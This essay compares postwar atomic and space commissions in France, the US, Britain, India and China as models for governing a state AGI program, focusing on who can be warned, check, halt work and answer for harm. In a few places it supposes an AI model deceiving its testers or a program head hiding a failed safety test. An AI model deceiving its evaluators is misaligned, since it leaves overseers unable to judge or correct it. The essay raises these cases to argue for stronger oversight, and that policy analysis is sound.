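# What atomic and space commissions teach about designing a state AGI program

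## The commissions and the idea of a state AI program

Between 1945 and 1972, France, the United States, Britain and India took atomic energy, and later space, out of their ordinary ministries and gave them to special bodies. Most of these were commissions, small governing bodies with their own legal or executive powers over one technology. They hired their own scientists, often worked in secret and spent public money under looser rules than a normal department. Some built nuclear weapons, and nearly all at first supervised their own safety.

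The record of the atomic and space commissions matters again because governments and their advisers now discuss building artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a similar way. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work; US official documents of 2026 often use "super intelligence" for the most advanced AI. A state AI program is a government-owned, directed or controlled program to build AGI, regardless of who employs the researchers. Its scientists would want autonomy, meaning freedom to set goals, spend, hire and choose methods without approval from ordinary ministries. The public would want civilian oversight, meaning control and review by elected or appointed civilians rather than by the armed forces or the program's own staff. Secrecy makes that oversight harder because it hides the program's work from outside reviewers.

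### Why atomic energy and space left the ministries

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to the Department of Energy, and most Americans learned of it only after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Congress then had to decide who would run it. An early proposal, the May-Johnson bill, provided for military oversight, and scientists who had worked on the bomb became political activists during the fight over control, as the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* recounts. The law that passed in 1946 put five civilian commissioners in charge of the whole project. Their agency, the United States Atomic Energy Commission (the US atomic commission, to distinguish it from India's), ran from 1947 to 1975 and answered to the president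 and to a congressional oversight committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (the Joint Committee). The law also created Restricted Data, a legal category that makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it exists, unless the government declassifies it.

In France the main concern was administration. The provisional government under Charles de Gaulle created the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA) by decree. The *Ordonnance instituant un Commissariat français à l'énergie atomique* (1945), published in the Journal officiel de la République française, explains that the CEA had to be very close to the government because the country's fate might depend on this branch of science, and that it would achieve nothing without great freedom of action. The head of government therefore chaired its committee, a scientist with the title of high commissioner directed the research, and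 an administrator general managed the finances. The CEA kept its books as a business would, and the decree exempted it from three sets of ordinary state financial controls. The drafters admitted that French public law had nothing else like it and said nobody could invoke it as a precedent, but anyone who now proposes the CEA as a model for AI is using it as one.

Approval was also quick. The text reached de Gaulle on 14 October 1945 and the government approved it on 18 October, according to the CEA's *Pioniere von gestern Wegbereiter von morgen*. Coutrot's *La création du Commissariat à l'énergie atomique* (1981) contrasts this speed with the slow compromises that often accompany modernisation in a normally functioning democracy.

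Britain's atomic program began inside the Ministry of Supply and left it in 1954. Winston Churchill had told the Commons a year earlier that he wanted "the most rapid and economical development" of atomic energy, both military and industrial (Hansard 1953). David Eccles, the minister who introduced the bill in the Commons, made the fuller case for the change (Hansard, *Atomic Energy Authority Bill*). He said the work had cost over £100 million between 1946 and 1951, now cost more than £50 million a year, and was growing from a laboratory into an industry. He argued that the new authority had to be free to match what its experts could earn elsewhere, because other countries wanted them too. He thought hardly any subject was less suited to being "meticulously administered according to past decisions".

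He also said that secrecy had made the ministry workable, because it shielded officials from parliamentary questions and members of Parliament could not find out what the program cost. Once part of the work became public, a ministry was the wrong place for it. In the Lords, the responsible minister, Lord Salisbury, added that military and civil reactors had begun to compete for a limited supply of fissile material (Hansard, 1954). Neither the minister who armed the services nor the minister for fuel could fairly decide between them, so the government gave that task to the Lord President of the Council, a senior cabinet minister with no department of his own.

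India put its atomic work directly under the prime minister in 1954. Four years later it set up the present Atomic Energy Commission with "full executive and financial powers", according to the Department of Atomic Energy's *History*. The new commission replaced a weaker one from 1948 that had been under the department for scientific research. Jha, in *India's Department of Atomic Energy*, writes that leading scientists were free to recruit and train new talent. From 1961 the same department paid for India's first space research. Rajan (1987), in *Management of the Indian Space Programme*, credited the atomic structure with freeing the space scientists from the "needlessly inelastic rules" of other departments. When India gave space its own commission in 1972, it copied that structure. To reduce delays, one man chaired the Space Commission, headed the Department of Space and ran the Indian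 Space Research Organisation (ISRO). Rajan worked at ISRO and warned readers of his possible bias, but his account of why insiders liked the design is probably reliable.

The United States created NASA, its civilian space agency, in response to alarm over Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. The White House built it around an older aeronautics committee and added rocket engineers from defence programs, according to NASA's *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1958). A single administrator, rather than a commission, runs the agency under the president. The founding law, reprinted in NASA's *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958), left weapons and military operations to the Department of Defense and let the president settle disputes over whether an activity belonged to NASA or the department. It required the "widest practicable and appropriate dissemination"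 of results. To help NASA recruit scarce experts, it let the administrator hire up to 260 people outside the civil service rules on appointment and pay.

### The main bodies compared

In the last column of the table, "dual mandate" means that a body must both promote a technology and regulate its safety.

| Body | Founded | Answered to | Built weapons? | Who regulated its safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
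| France's CEA | 30 October 1945 | Head of government; later several ministers | Yes; first French test in 1960 | At first its own protection service; outside regulators came later |
| US atomic commission | Act of 1946; at work from 1947 | President and the Joint Committee | Yes | Itself |
| India's atomic commission | 10 August 1948; present form 1 March 1958 | Prime minister | Yes; tests in 1974 and 1998 | From 1983, a board that reported to the commission |
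| UK Atomic Energy Authority | Act of 4 June 1954 | Lord President; prime minister from 1957; other ministers from 1959 | Yes, until 1973 | Mostly itself at first; state inspectors gained powers under a 1974 law and licensed its sites from 1990 |
| NASA | Act of 29 July 1958; opened 1 October 1958 | President | No | Itself |
| India's Space Commission | June 1972 | Prime minister | No | An office at ISRO's own headquarters |

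India's atomic program stayed directly under the prime minister, but those of Britain and France did not. Responsibility for the British authority passed from the prime minister to several other ministers and then to the Department of Energy in 1974, according to The National Archives' *Records of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority and its predecessors*. A 2016 French decree, reproduced by Ineris (2016), puts the CEA under the ministers for energy, research, industry and defence.

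Outside safety regulation came late or only in part. In France, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique's *Règlement général sur la protection contre les radiations* (1953) required heads of department to report every planned radiation source, start-up and modification, but only to another service of the CEA. The British authority reorganised after an accident at its Windscale site in October 1957, and in 1959 it formed a Health and Safety Branch that was separate from the groups running the plants but still inside the authority's headquarters. State safety inspectors had powers over the authority under the 1974 law, but it did not need a nuclear site licence until *The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 (Repeal and Modifications) Regulations 1990* (1990) removed the words "other than the Authority" from the licensing law. In Hansard (1988), the minister who announced the change said the authority's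 sites should face the same licensing as other commercial sites because it now operated as a trading fund.

### What a state AI program could mean

Full public ownership is at one end of the range. The state would employ the researchers, own the data centers and hold the finished models, much as the CEA and the British authority employed their own scientists and ran their own reactors. A milder version follows the US atomic commission, which owned its laboratories and factories but paid universities and companies to run most of them. A government might likewise own the computers and the models and hire an existing AI lab to do the training. In either version, a public official would decide what to build next, and the state would own the program's secrets.

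At the other end, private labs keep their staff and property while the government steers them through large contracts, priority access to scarce chips, security rules, or a legal right to approve or forbid a training run. The Genesis Mission, the US Department of Energy's AI program for science, falls somewhere between the two ends. Steering private labs is cheaper and faster to set up than ownership. But a lab under state direction answers to both its owners and the government, and each can assume that the other is watching for danger.

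The best-known proposal is closer to the private end than its name suggests. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* urged that "Congress establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security implications of trade with China. The commission only advises and does not govern any technology. All 12 members approved the report, and the AGI program was the first of its 32 recommendations. The report defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

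They asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the money to pay for them. They also asked the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX Rating", the mark of highest national priority. The policy writer Dean Ball explained in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that such a rating lets the government move to the front of the queue for chips, data center capacity, models and electrical transformers, but not seize private property.

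Ball also found that the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" appeared nowhere else in the report of nearly 800 pages, and he suspected the recommendation was a trial balloon. It does not say who would lead the program, whether the top labs would have to merge, whether their many foreign employees could stay, or whether the military would ever release the result to the public. It also does not name anyone who would inspect the work or could stop it, which is a surprising gap in a plan to build machines that can outthink any human. The trade bulletin *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations* pointed out at the time that Congress often does not act on this commission's advice. Still, the proposal drew replies from people who wanted a different historical model.

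### Safety accountability

Safety accountability is the set of duties that determine who must be told of a danger, who can check without relying on the program's word, who can halt the work, and who answers to a legislature, a court or the public if harm follows. Stop authority is the legal power to halt a test, a facility or a program. An official may hesitate to use it against a head of government who wants speed, so some designs add removal protection, a rule that lets the government dismiss an official only for stated causes.

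The *Atomic Energy Authority Act 1954* (1954) is a good test of the questions about reporting, inspection, halting work and accountability, because its provisions on them are so uneven. The authority had to give the Lord President a yearly report and any information he asked for, and he could cut passages on security grounds before Parliament saw the report. Officers from two ministries could enter the authority's premises and sample radioactive waste. At sites the government had closed under the Official Secrets Act, the authority could turn away most other officials with a right of entry, though they could appeal to the Lord President. He could order the authority to do or stop anything after consulting it, but he was not to interfere in detail unless overriding national interests required it. He was responsible to Parliament, and people harmed by the authority's radiation could sue, since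 the Act gave the authority a duty to prevent such harm and denied it the Crown's legal privileges.

So it was clear in Britain who could stop the work and who would be to blame if it went wrong. But independent checking was weak, because the one minister who could halt the work relied largely on the authority for what he knew about it.

The same four questions apply to every design below, and there are five competing views on how to answer them. Admirers of the Indian arrangement want a commission that answers only to the head of government, because a short chain of command can both act and stop quickly. Others want a civilian commission overseen by a strong legislative committee, as the United States had with the Joint Committee. Critics of the dual mandate argue that whoever builds AGI must not also regulate its safety. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial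 General Intelligence*, prefer an open civilian effort like NASA's Apollo program, because they believe secret, military development would destroy public trust. Sceptics, including Ball, doubt that much can be learned from bombs and moon rockets about a general-purpose technology that private companies already build and sell.

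## The case for a commission that answers only to the head of government

A new type of reactor or rocket can take ten or twenty years to develop, longer than most ministers stay in office. The finance ministry can delay the money, the recruitment board can delay the hiring and the public works department can delay the buildings. If the project then fails, each can blame the others. Admirers of India's arrangement would put one scientist in charge, protect the budget and let that person see the prime minister at any time. The scientist would then find it hard to blame others for a failure, and the prime minister would know whom to dismiss.

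Ashok Parthasarathi, a former science adviser to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi, wrote in The Hindu in January 2014 that almost every discussion of India's military research included a call for a defence commission modelled on the atomic and space ones. He thought most people calling for one knew little about how those two commissions worked.

In a state AI program, a direct line to the head of government could also improve safety. Engineers might notice during training that a model is deceiving its testers. In an ordinary government, their warning might pass through a lab director, an agency head, a junior minister and a Cabinet committee, and any of them could soften it. In the Indian design, it would pass through only the chairman before reaching the prime minister, who could stop the program.

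### How India's design works

The design came from the physicist Homi Bhabha. In his *Note on the Organization of Atomic Energy in India*, Bhabha (1948) asked Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru for a body of about three people with executive power, answerable "directly to the Prime Minister without any intervening link". According to Eurasia Review's *Homi Bhabha*, an admiring opinion piece that quotes the note, he objected to India's existing research board because it had 28 members, including officials and industrialists, could only advise, and, he thought, could not handle secret matters. The government created a commission that August, but Bhabha did not get one with the powers he wanted until 1958.

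Most importantly, the prime minister is also the minister responsible for the atomic and space commissions. According to Parthasarathi, their chairmen meet the prime minister whenever they want and send files directly. Some governments have added a junior minister, but only to take over parliamentary questions and similar work. Answering directly to the prime minister prevents a rival minister from blocking the program or trading it away in a Cabinet dispute.

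A commission that answers only to the head of government also relies on someone with little time and usually no scientific training. When two members of Parliament asked about India's new Space Commission in August 1972, Indira Gandhi replied as prime minister and as minister of atomic energy, electronics, home affairs, information and broadcasting, and space (Lok Sabha, 1972). Her whole answer was that she had placed a copy of the founding resolution in the library. Nehru had told the Lok Sabha, the lower house, that as a layman he could not pretend to know much about the science and had to rely on his scientific colleagues (Lok Sabha, 1958). The house had two hours to debate the atomic energy department's entire budget, and the first member to speak after Nehru complained that nobody could do the subject justice in five minutes.

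Under the 1958 resolution, the secretary of the Department of Atomic Energy, its most senior official, automatically chairs India's atomic commission, as the department's *Atomic Energy Commission* explains. Combining the posts prevents a common failure in which one body sets a policy and another quietly ignores it. Bhabha held both posts and also directed the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research and the atomic research establishment at Trombay, near Bombay, which already had about 700 staff. The drawback is that the chairman does not have to persuade a separate official. In most governments, a scientist who wants a new reactor must convince a sceptical official, who sometimes rejects weak plans.

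The commission is small and senior. Nehru told the Lok Sabha (1958) that it would have three to seven members, and it began with three. The current list has 12, including the cabinet secretary (who heads the civil service), the prime minister's principal secretary, the national security adviser, the foreign secretary and the official in charge of government expenditure. Because these officials are members, the commission can settle a dispute with another ministry in one meeting, and the prime minister's closest aides hear what the scientists are planning.

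But the chairman recommends the other members, and the prime minister approves them for one calendar year at a time. Every scientist or engineer on the current list is listed with a current or past post in the atomic department, except for a former secretary of the Department of Science and Technology. So the members independent of the chairman mostly lack the training to dispute a reactor design, and most who have it made their careers in the department he runs.

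The cleverest part of the design is the member for finance, who holds the rank of a secretary to the government. Ordinary Indian ministries need the finance ministry's approval to spend above set limits, but the commissions can get it from their own finance member. The Department of Space's *Book of Financial Powers* (2018) calls this an "in-built machinery for expenditure control". It avoids long correspondence with officials who lack technical knowledge, but someone trained in public finance still has to agree. Parliament still votes the budget, the government's general financial rules still apply, and the Cabinet must approve the largest projects.

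Nehru also assigned the first finance member most of Bhabha's administrative work so that Bhabha could concentrate on policy and science. The same person was therefore supposed to restrain the chairman's spending and reduce his workload. A notification from the Atomic Energy Commission (2025) shows that the Space Commission's finance member now holds the same post on the atomic commission. She can question a cost estimate in either program, but her post does not require her to judge whether a design is safe.

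The department could also hire without the Union Public Service Commission, build without the Central Public Works Department and buy equipment without the government's central purchasing office. According to an article in Eurasia Review, the program would have moved very slowly if it had gone through them. The government also concentrated its nuclear specialists and equipment at Trombay. Nehru defended that choice in the Lok Sabha in April 1958, saying that money mattered much less than trained people. Universities were asking for expensive equipment of their own, and he argued that spreading the few specialists across the country would produce nothing but "fine lectures". The number of graduate scientists and engineers at Trombay had risen from 320 to more than 600 in a year. Leading AI researchers are about as scarce today, so a government could make almost the same argument for concentrating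 them in one place.

The 1958 resolution combined these powers in one body. *Unfriendly guardians* (Ji, 2021) quotes its statement that the government had modelled the commission "more or less, on the lines of the Railway Board", which ran the state railways. This is an odd model for a laboratory, because railway passengers notice when trains are late, while the atomic program had almost no customers for many years. Ji also mentions that Vikram Sarabhai, who then led both programs, wanted to give space the same standing as atomic energy, but Indira Gandhi and her chief aide resisted. Sarabhai died in December 1971, and the Space Commission followed in 1972, with the same financial powers as the atomic department.

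### What the programs delivered

The space programme is the admirers' best evidence. *These scientists were also institution builders* (2022), a celebratory article in *Shaastra*, says that engineers who had never seen a satellite built Aryabhata, India's first, in two and a half years, working in leaky sheds with asbestos roofs. Under later chairmen, ISRO developed communications satellites, two families of launch vehicles and a Mars mission that met tight deadlines. *Shaastra* credits Satish Dhawan, chairman from 1972 to 1984, with procedures that ISRO still follows, and says he took the blame himself when missions failed.

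The atomic record is more mixed. *India's nuclear journey* (Basu, 2026) recounts that the country's first research reactor started in August 1956 and its first nuclear power station, with two American reactors, opened in 1969. *India's first fast-breeder nuclear reactor achieves criticality* (Physics World, 2026) reports that by April 2026 India had almost 9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity from 24 plants. The government wants 100 gigawatts by 2047. That is a modest return on seven decades of protected funding, although India can now build its own power reactors in series. *Start-up milestones for Indian plants* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the fourth of 16 Indian-designed 700-megawatt reactors received permission in November 2026 to approach its first chain reaction. That month another reactor restarted after a 600-day refurbishment, its operator's fastest.

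The space program may have done better because outsiders could see its results. They can tell whether a satellite reached orbit even if ISRO withholds the failure report. The same structure worked less well for the reactors, where only insiders could tell whether the work was on course. AGI research is closer to the reactors in this respect, because a program could report steady progress for years while outsiders could not tell how dangerous its models had become.

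Both programs depended heavily on who was chairman. Bhabha died in an air crash in January 1966. Ji shows from government papers that the prime minister's secretariat favoured Sarabhai as his successor from the start, even though Sarabhai had doubts about a bomb and saw the nuclear program very differently from Bhabha. By appointing Sarabhai, the prime minister changed the program's direction more than Parliament had in ten years of budget debates.

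### Parthasarathi's criticism

Parthasarathi, who had been secretary of several government science departments, wrote that the chairman and the member for research decide among themselves which projects to undertake, in what order, at what cost and by when, and that the same people then carry them out. "There is no one to ask", he wrote, why India should have a Moon program or whether it should set itself different goals. So when a project runs years late or far over budget, nobody outside has the standing to hold anyone to account. His two examples were the fast breeder reactor and the GSLV, ISRO's larger launch vehicle.

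He compared this with India's Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), which develops weapons for the armed forces. If a weapon is late, the service that ordered it and the defence ministry's finance secretary can demand a review, cancel the project or buy a foreign weapon instead. Foreign suppliers constantly tell the services that they can deliver sooner. In atomic energy and in space, the same organisation designs, develops and uses the technology, and also decides whether to import.

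His comparison has a weakness, because DRDO also has long delays. India began work on its light combat aircraft in the 1980s, and the air force formed the first squadron in 2016, so a demanding customer does not guarantee that a project will finish on time. Still, the air force could buy foreign jets while it waited, and everyone knew the aircraft was late.

Parthasarathi objected more to the commissions' lack of a customer than to their autonomy. He did not want to abolish them, and he thought a defence commission might be worth having for its administrative and financial powers. A state AI program might be better placed than India's reactor builders were, because private labs already sell powerful models that officials could compare with the program's work. That advantage would disappear if the program absorbed the labs.

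### The fast breeder reactor

A breeder reactor produces more fissile fuel than it uses. India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor, at Kalpakkam on the south-east coast, burns a mixture of uranium and plutonium. Fast neutrons from its core turn the uranium around the core into more plutonium. The department sees such reactors as a step toward later reactors that would run on India's large reserves of thorium.

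Construction of India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor began in 2004, and the department planned to start the reactor in 2010. It reached criticality, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, on 6 April 2026. IPFM's *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026), from an international panel of experts on nuclear materials, gives the costs that a parliamentary committee noted that year.

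| | Original plan | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2010 | First criticality on 6 April 2026 |
| Cost of the reactor | ₹3,492 crore (about $1.7 billion) | ₹8,181 crore (about $3.9 billion) |
| Plant to reprocess its fuel | 2014 | December 2029 |

A crore is ten million rupees, and the dollar figures adjust for local prices. Nuclear Engineering International puts the final cost slightly lower, at about ₹7,700 crore, still more than double the estimate. Criticality is only the start of testing, and officials had told a panel of lawmakers that the reactor would probably be complete by September 2026, according to the Deccan Herald. If the reprocessing plant opens on its latest scheduled date, that will be more than three years after the reactor first went critical. Until then, the reactor cannot recycle its own fuel as planned.

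The organisations involved closely fit Parthasarathi's description. An institute of the atomic department designed the reactor and a government company under the same department built it, as World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian fast breeder reactor* reports. The board that licensed it reports to India's atomic commission. The Department of Atomic Energy's *Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam, Tamil Nadu attains First Criticality* (2026) called first criticality a landmark achievement and noted that the department's secretary, who also chairs the commission, was present. The American Nuclear Society's *India’s PFBR attains criticality at last* (2026) pointed out that the announcement did not mention the delay of more than 15 years.

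Some of the delay had good causes. The Indian Ocean tsunami struck the site in December 2004, soon after work began, and engineers had to reconsider the safety features. Rediff's *India Nuclear Journey Takes A Hanuman Leap* (2026) also lists technical problems and the safety reviews that followed the Fukushima accident in Japan. Those reviews were justified, but the accident happened in March 2011, after the reactor was due to start, and one tsunami in the first months of construction can hardly explain a 15-year delay.

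Breeders have also gone badly in countries with quite different institutions, as IPFM says, so the commission did not create all these difficulties. But the US Congress stopped paying for the Clinch River breeder in 1983, and a new French government announced the closure of the Superphénix breeder in 1997. In India, no outside body with comparable power seriously asked whether to continue, and the system gave nobody outside the department the job of doing so. India may have been right to persist, and it may yet build the six further breeders it has planned.

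The long delay also weakens the claim that this design creates one accountable leader. Six chairmen and two prime ministers held office between the start of construction and the first chain reaction. The chairman who promised the reactor for 2010 had left by the time it was late, and his successors could say they had inherited the problem.

### The Antrix–Devas contract

In January 2005 Antrix, the company that sells ISRO's services, signed a contract with Devas Multimedia, a new firm that former ISRO employees had set up. Antrix agreed to lease Devas nearly all the capacity of two future satellites, GSAT-6 and GSAT-6A, for mobile television and internet services. The government would pay for the satellites, although customers who wanted their own satellites normally had to finance them.

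The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Report on hybrid satellite digital multimedia broadcasting service agreement with Devas* (2012) traced the approvals step by step. The auditor's office, which the constitution makes independent of the government, compared the contract with what the Department of Space had told each approving body.

| Date | Body | What it did | What it did not know |
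|---|---|---|---|
| May 2005 | Space Commission | Approved GSAT-6 | Antrix had signed with Devas four months earlier, and the satellite was for Devas alone |
| September 2005 | Finance ministry | Asked what GSAT-6 would earn | The department cited existing agreements with "users", but there was only one user |
| November 2005 | Cabinet | Approved GSAT-6 at ₹269 crore | The department reported "several firm expressions of interest" and did not name Devas |
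| October 2009 | Space Commission | Approved GSAT-6A at ₹147 crore | This satellite was also for Devas, and the papers did not compare its cost with that of GSAT-6 |

From November 2007 the Space Commission could approve projects of up to ₹150 crore by itself, and anything larger had to go to the Cabinet. The second satellite, GSAT-6A, was very similar to GSAT-6, but the department left ₹34 crore of insurance out of its estimate and put several other items lower than before, which kept the total ₹3 crore under the limit. The department replied that the budget for GSAT-6 had included spare parts for both satellites. Even assuming this was true, the auditors found ₹57 crore missing from the estimate.

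G. Madhavan Nair had a part in nearly every step of the Devas deal. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India found that, while secretary of the Department of Space, he also chaired ISRO, Antrix, the Space Commission and the committee that coordinated the use of India's communications satellites. As head of ISRO, he appointed the group that studied the Devas proposal, and the group had no financial expert. As chairman of Antrix, he authorised the signing of the deal, and as secretary he sent the Cabinet the misleading note. He chaired both Space Commission meetings that approved the satellites. The coordinating committee, where other ministries could have objected, did not meet after 2004.

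A finance member inside the department can refuse a bad contract only if someone sends it for review. Neither the finance member, who should have been the safeguard, nor the law ministry vetted this one. The department explained that it had reused a template the law ministry had approved for an earlier lease.

Other inquiries agreed that the deal had been concealed but differed on how bad it was. In February 2011 the government appointed a two-member review committee, which included a member of the Space Commission. The committee confirmed that neither the commission nor the Cabinet had known of the agreement, according to The Hindu. The Hindu also reported that a later inquiry under a former anti-corruption commissioner found it "very curious" that the Cabinet had not known. But a minister told the Lok Sabha that the review committee had found no underselling of radio spectrum, only financial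 and strategic gaps, procedural lapses and a lack of transparency. The auditors were much harsher and called the deal "a classic case of public investment for private profit".

This contract put nobody's life at risk, but safety warnings would follow the same route. It would be hard to assemble a more powerful group of overseers than the Space Commission, which included the cabinet secretary, the national security adviser and the prime minister's principal secretary. They approved both satellites anyway, because the chairman's own department had written the papers they were given. The head of an AI program could mislead an equally powerful board about a failed safety test by leaving one page out of the summary.

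### What defenders say

Defenders can point out that India's system eventually corrected itself. ISRO got a new chairman in 2009, and that December it asked a one-man committee to examine the Devas agreement. The Space Commission decided to annul the contract in July 2010, before the press exposed the deal. Antrix got its own full-time head in 2011. The department also promised that the Space Commission would meet at least every three months and that members would receive their papers, including the finance member's comments, two weeks ahead. In 2020 the government added more members from outside the space program, including the foreign secretary and a senior industry official, according to the Observer Research Foundation.

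These changes were useful, but the inquiry began only under a new chairman, nearly five years after the signature. The reforms also kept the central feature of the design, and one person still chairs the Space Commission, heads the department and runs ISRO. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India had concluded that the same person should not hold all the crucial posts.

Another defence is that Bhabha was not the "law unto himself" that his critics described. An article in Eurasia Review reached this conclusion from his office orders. Bhabha gave the heads of Trombay's divisions one vote each on its scientific committee and let the majority decide. In February 1960, two years before Parliament passed a law with safety provisions, he made each division head responsible for the safe handling of radioactive material. He also authorised the radiation protection staff to question anyone about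 their work.

Bhabha's order was probably better than what many laboratories had at the time. He also had a reason to issue it. When his institute in Bombay first created a radiation protection unit, around 1953, the unit found several physics laboratories contaminated above the permitted level. But Bhabha could withdraw any of these rules as freely as he had made them. The quoted passages allow the protection staff to ask questions but don't mention stopping an experiment.

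Parthasarathi exaggerated when he wrote that there was nobody to hold the commissions to account. Auditors publicly criticized the Devas contract in detail, and a parliamentary committee published the breeder's rising cost. However, the auditors arrived years after the contract, and the lawmakers could only record a cost that had already more than doubled. Both were also looking at money, which leaves records that an accountant can follow. A generalist would find much less evidence of an unsafe reactor design or a deceptive AI model.

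### France and China

France's CEA also answered to the head of government, but it split its leadership between a high commissioner, who led the science, and an administrator general. In theory each could restrain the other, and the government could hear two opinions. That worked only while the two had similar authority. The first high commissioner, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a communist who publicly opposed work on nuclear weapons, and the government dismissed him in 1950. A reorganisation the next year gave the administrator general more authority than the high commissioner.

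The CEA's link to the head of government was also weak. France had about a dozen governments between 1951 and 1958, some lasting only a few months, while the CEA's officials stayed in place. A commission that answers only to the head of government has very little supervision when that person changes so often.

This affected France's bomb programme. In 1952 parliament approved a five-year plan for reactors that would produce plutonium, which could be used in both power stations and weapons. At the end of 1954 the head of government, Pierre Mendès France, discussed a bomb with ministers and officials but announced no decision. The CEA soon created a weapons office with a bland name. In April 1955 his successor, Edgar Faure, said publicly that France would not work on nuclear weapons, but a month later ministers in his government signed a secret agreement that sent defence money to the CEA.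 Félix Gaillard finally ordered preparations for a test in April 1958. By then the CEA had been working towards one for years, and France exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

In November 1962, China's leaders created what became the Central Special Committee to speed up a bomb program that had lost its Soviet help. Premier Zhou Enlai chaired it, and its other members were seven vice-premiers and seven ministers. One ministry ran the laboratories and factories, and the committee made every other ministry supply the metals, instruments and specialists that the laboratories needed. India, by contrast, had protected its scientists from the rest of the government. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, less than two years after creating the committee.

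The Chinese committee is probably the most impressive of these bodies at meeting a deadline. It also separated the people who set the goal from the scientists who pursued it, a separation Parthasarathi found missing in India. But all its members served the leadership that had secretly decided in 1955 to build the bomb, and none of them had the job of asking whether China should have one. The public learned of the program when the government announced the test.

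India moved towards a bomb more slowly and hesitantly. Nehru told Parliament in 1958 that the government was "not in the slightest interested in atomic bombs". Ji notes that by 1965 Nehru's successor, Lal Bahadur Shastri, had authorised Bhabha to study a nuclear explosion for peaceful purposes. India carried one out in 1974 without any open decision beforehand. So none of the three countries decided openly to build a bomb before the work was well under way. In China the leaders gave the order, while in France officials made the weapon possible before politicians had decided to build it. A state AI program could drift towards weapons more easily than France did, because a model that can find software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, without a separate factory or a new budget line.

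### The four questions of accountability

The design gives the chairman a right to tell the prime minister about a danger but puts no comparable duty on anyone below the chairman. A worried engineer has no independent way to reach the prime minister or the officials on the commission, so the short chain works well if the chairman is honest and alarmed but very badly if the chairman is the problem.

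Independent checking is the weakest part. The finance member can check spending from inside, and the national auditor can do so later. But the auditors published their findings on the Devas contract about seven years after it was signed, and an AI model can be obsolete within a year. For technical safety, the commission depends on its own scientists and on a regulator that reports to it.

The power to halt work is the design's great strength. The prime minister can stop a reactor or a launch without asking another minister, and the chairman, who runs the executing department, can do it sooner. In practice, though, stopping can be slow. Seven months passed between the Space Commission's decision to annul the Devas contract and the Cabinet committee's order to do it. The prime minister is also often the person who most wants the program to succeed, and nobody else in the design has the authority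 to stop it against the prime minister's wishes or is protected from removal.

The prime minister answers to Parliament afterwards, but this is a weaker check than it sounds. A parliament will rarely bring down a government over a late reactor, and members who get two hours a year and a copy of a resolution cannot learn enough to try. The prime minister can dismiss the chairman at once, but must first decide that something has gone wrong, and most of what the prime minister knows about the program comes from the chairman.

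## The case for a civilian commission watched by a strong committee of the legislature

Unlike India's design, the American law of 1946 made sure that people other than the head of government would hear about the atomic program. It gave the 18 members of Congress on the Joint Committee a legal right to know what the US atomic commission was doing. The president could not dismiss them. They had their own staff, wrote the laws on atomic energy and came to control much of the program's budget.

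A democracy normally keeps its government in check by making it publish what it does, but a secret program can publish very little, and a legislature of several hundred people finds it hard to keep a secret. Supporters of this arrangement would therefore choose a few trusted legislators, clear them to see everything, and give them the power to hold up money or change the law. Without that power, legislators who learned of a danger could do little about it.

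If a model deceived its testers, a state AI program overseen by such a committee would have to tell legislators from both parties, and one of them might well ask why the next training run should go ahead.

### The fight over the 1946 Act

On 6 September 1945, a month after Hiroshima, Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut introduced the Senate's first atomic energy bill, which was rudimentary and attracted little notice. The same day, Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed a joint committee of both houses to study atomic energy. The Senate agreed without debate, but the proposal failed in the House, where President Truman's allies preferred to leave the subject with existing committees that the Democrats controlled. The Congressional Research Service's study of the eventual Joint Committee, *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), describes what happened next.

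The War Department drafted the rival May-Johnson bill, which its sponsors introduced in October at the administration's request. It provided for a powerful commission and an administrator with broad authority, and it severely limited the president's power to remove the commissioners or the administrator. The House Military Affairs Committee approved the bill in November. Several senators objected that sending it to the equivalent Senate committee would suggest that atomic energy was only a weapon.

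McMahon used this quarrel to propose a special Senate committee on atomic energy, and Vandenberg, whose own plan had already failed, supported him. The Senate limited the committee to 11 members after Vandenberg argued that a large committee would spread responsibility too thinly and that the military would more readily trust a small one with secrets. McMahon became chairman although he was a freshman senator.

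Meanwhile the White House had second thoughts about the May-Johnson bill, particularly its limits on removing officials, and Truman privately withdrew his support. Some people now propose such limits as a safety measure for AI, but in 1945 they were part of the military's bill, and the White House saw them as a threat to presidential control. Both views are reasonable, because an official whom the president cannot easily dismiss can resist pressure to proceed unsafely but can also resist pressure to stop.

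McMahon's new bill, introduced that December, proposed a civilian agency with commissioners the president could remove and a joint committee to oversee them. The Senate passed it on 1 June 1946. The House rejected an attempt to send it back to the Military Affairs Committee, then passed it on 20 July by 256 votes to 79. Truman signed it on 1 August.

Congress hardly discussed the Joint Committee. Members argued instead about patents, private companies' access to the technology and whether the new commission could keep secrets. The law did not even specify whether a senator or a representative would chair the committee. Representative Clare Boothe Luce said that many members were torn between dislike of the commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and fear for national security. The Congressional Research Service suggested that this unease may explain why they accepted such a strong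 oversight committee.

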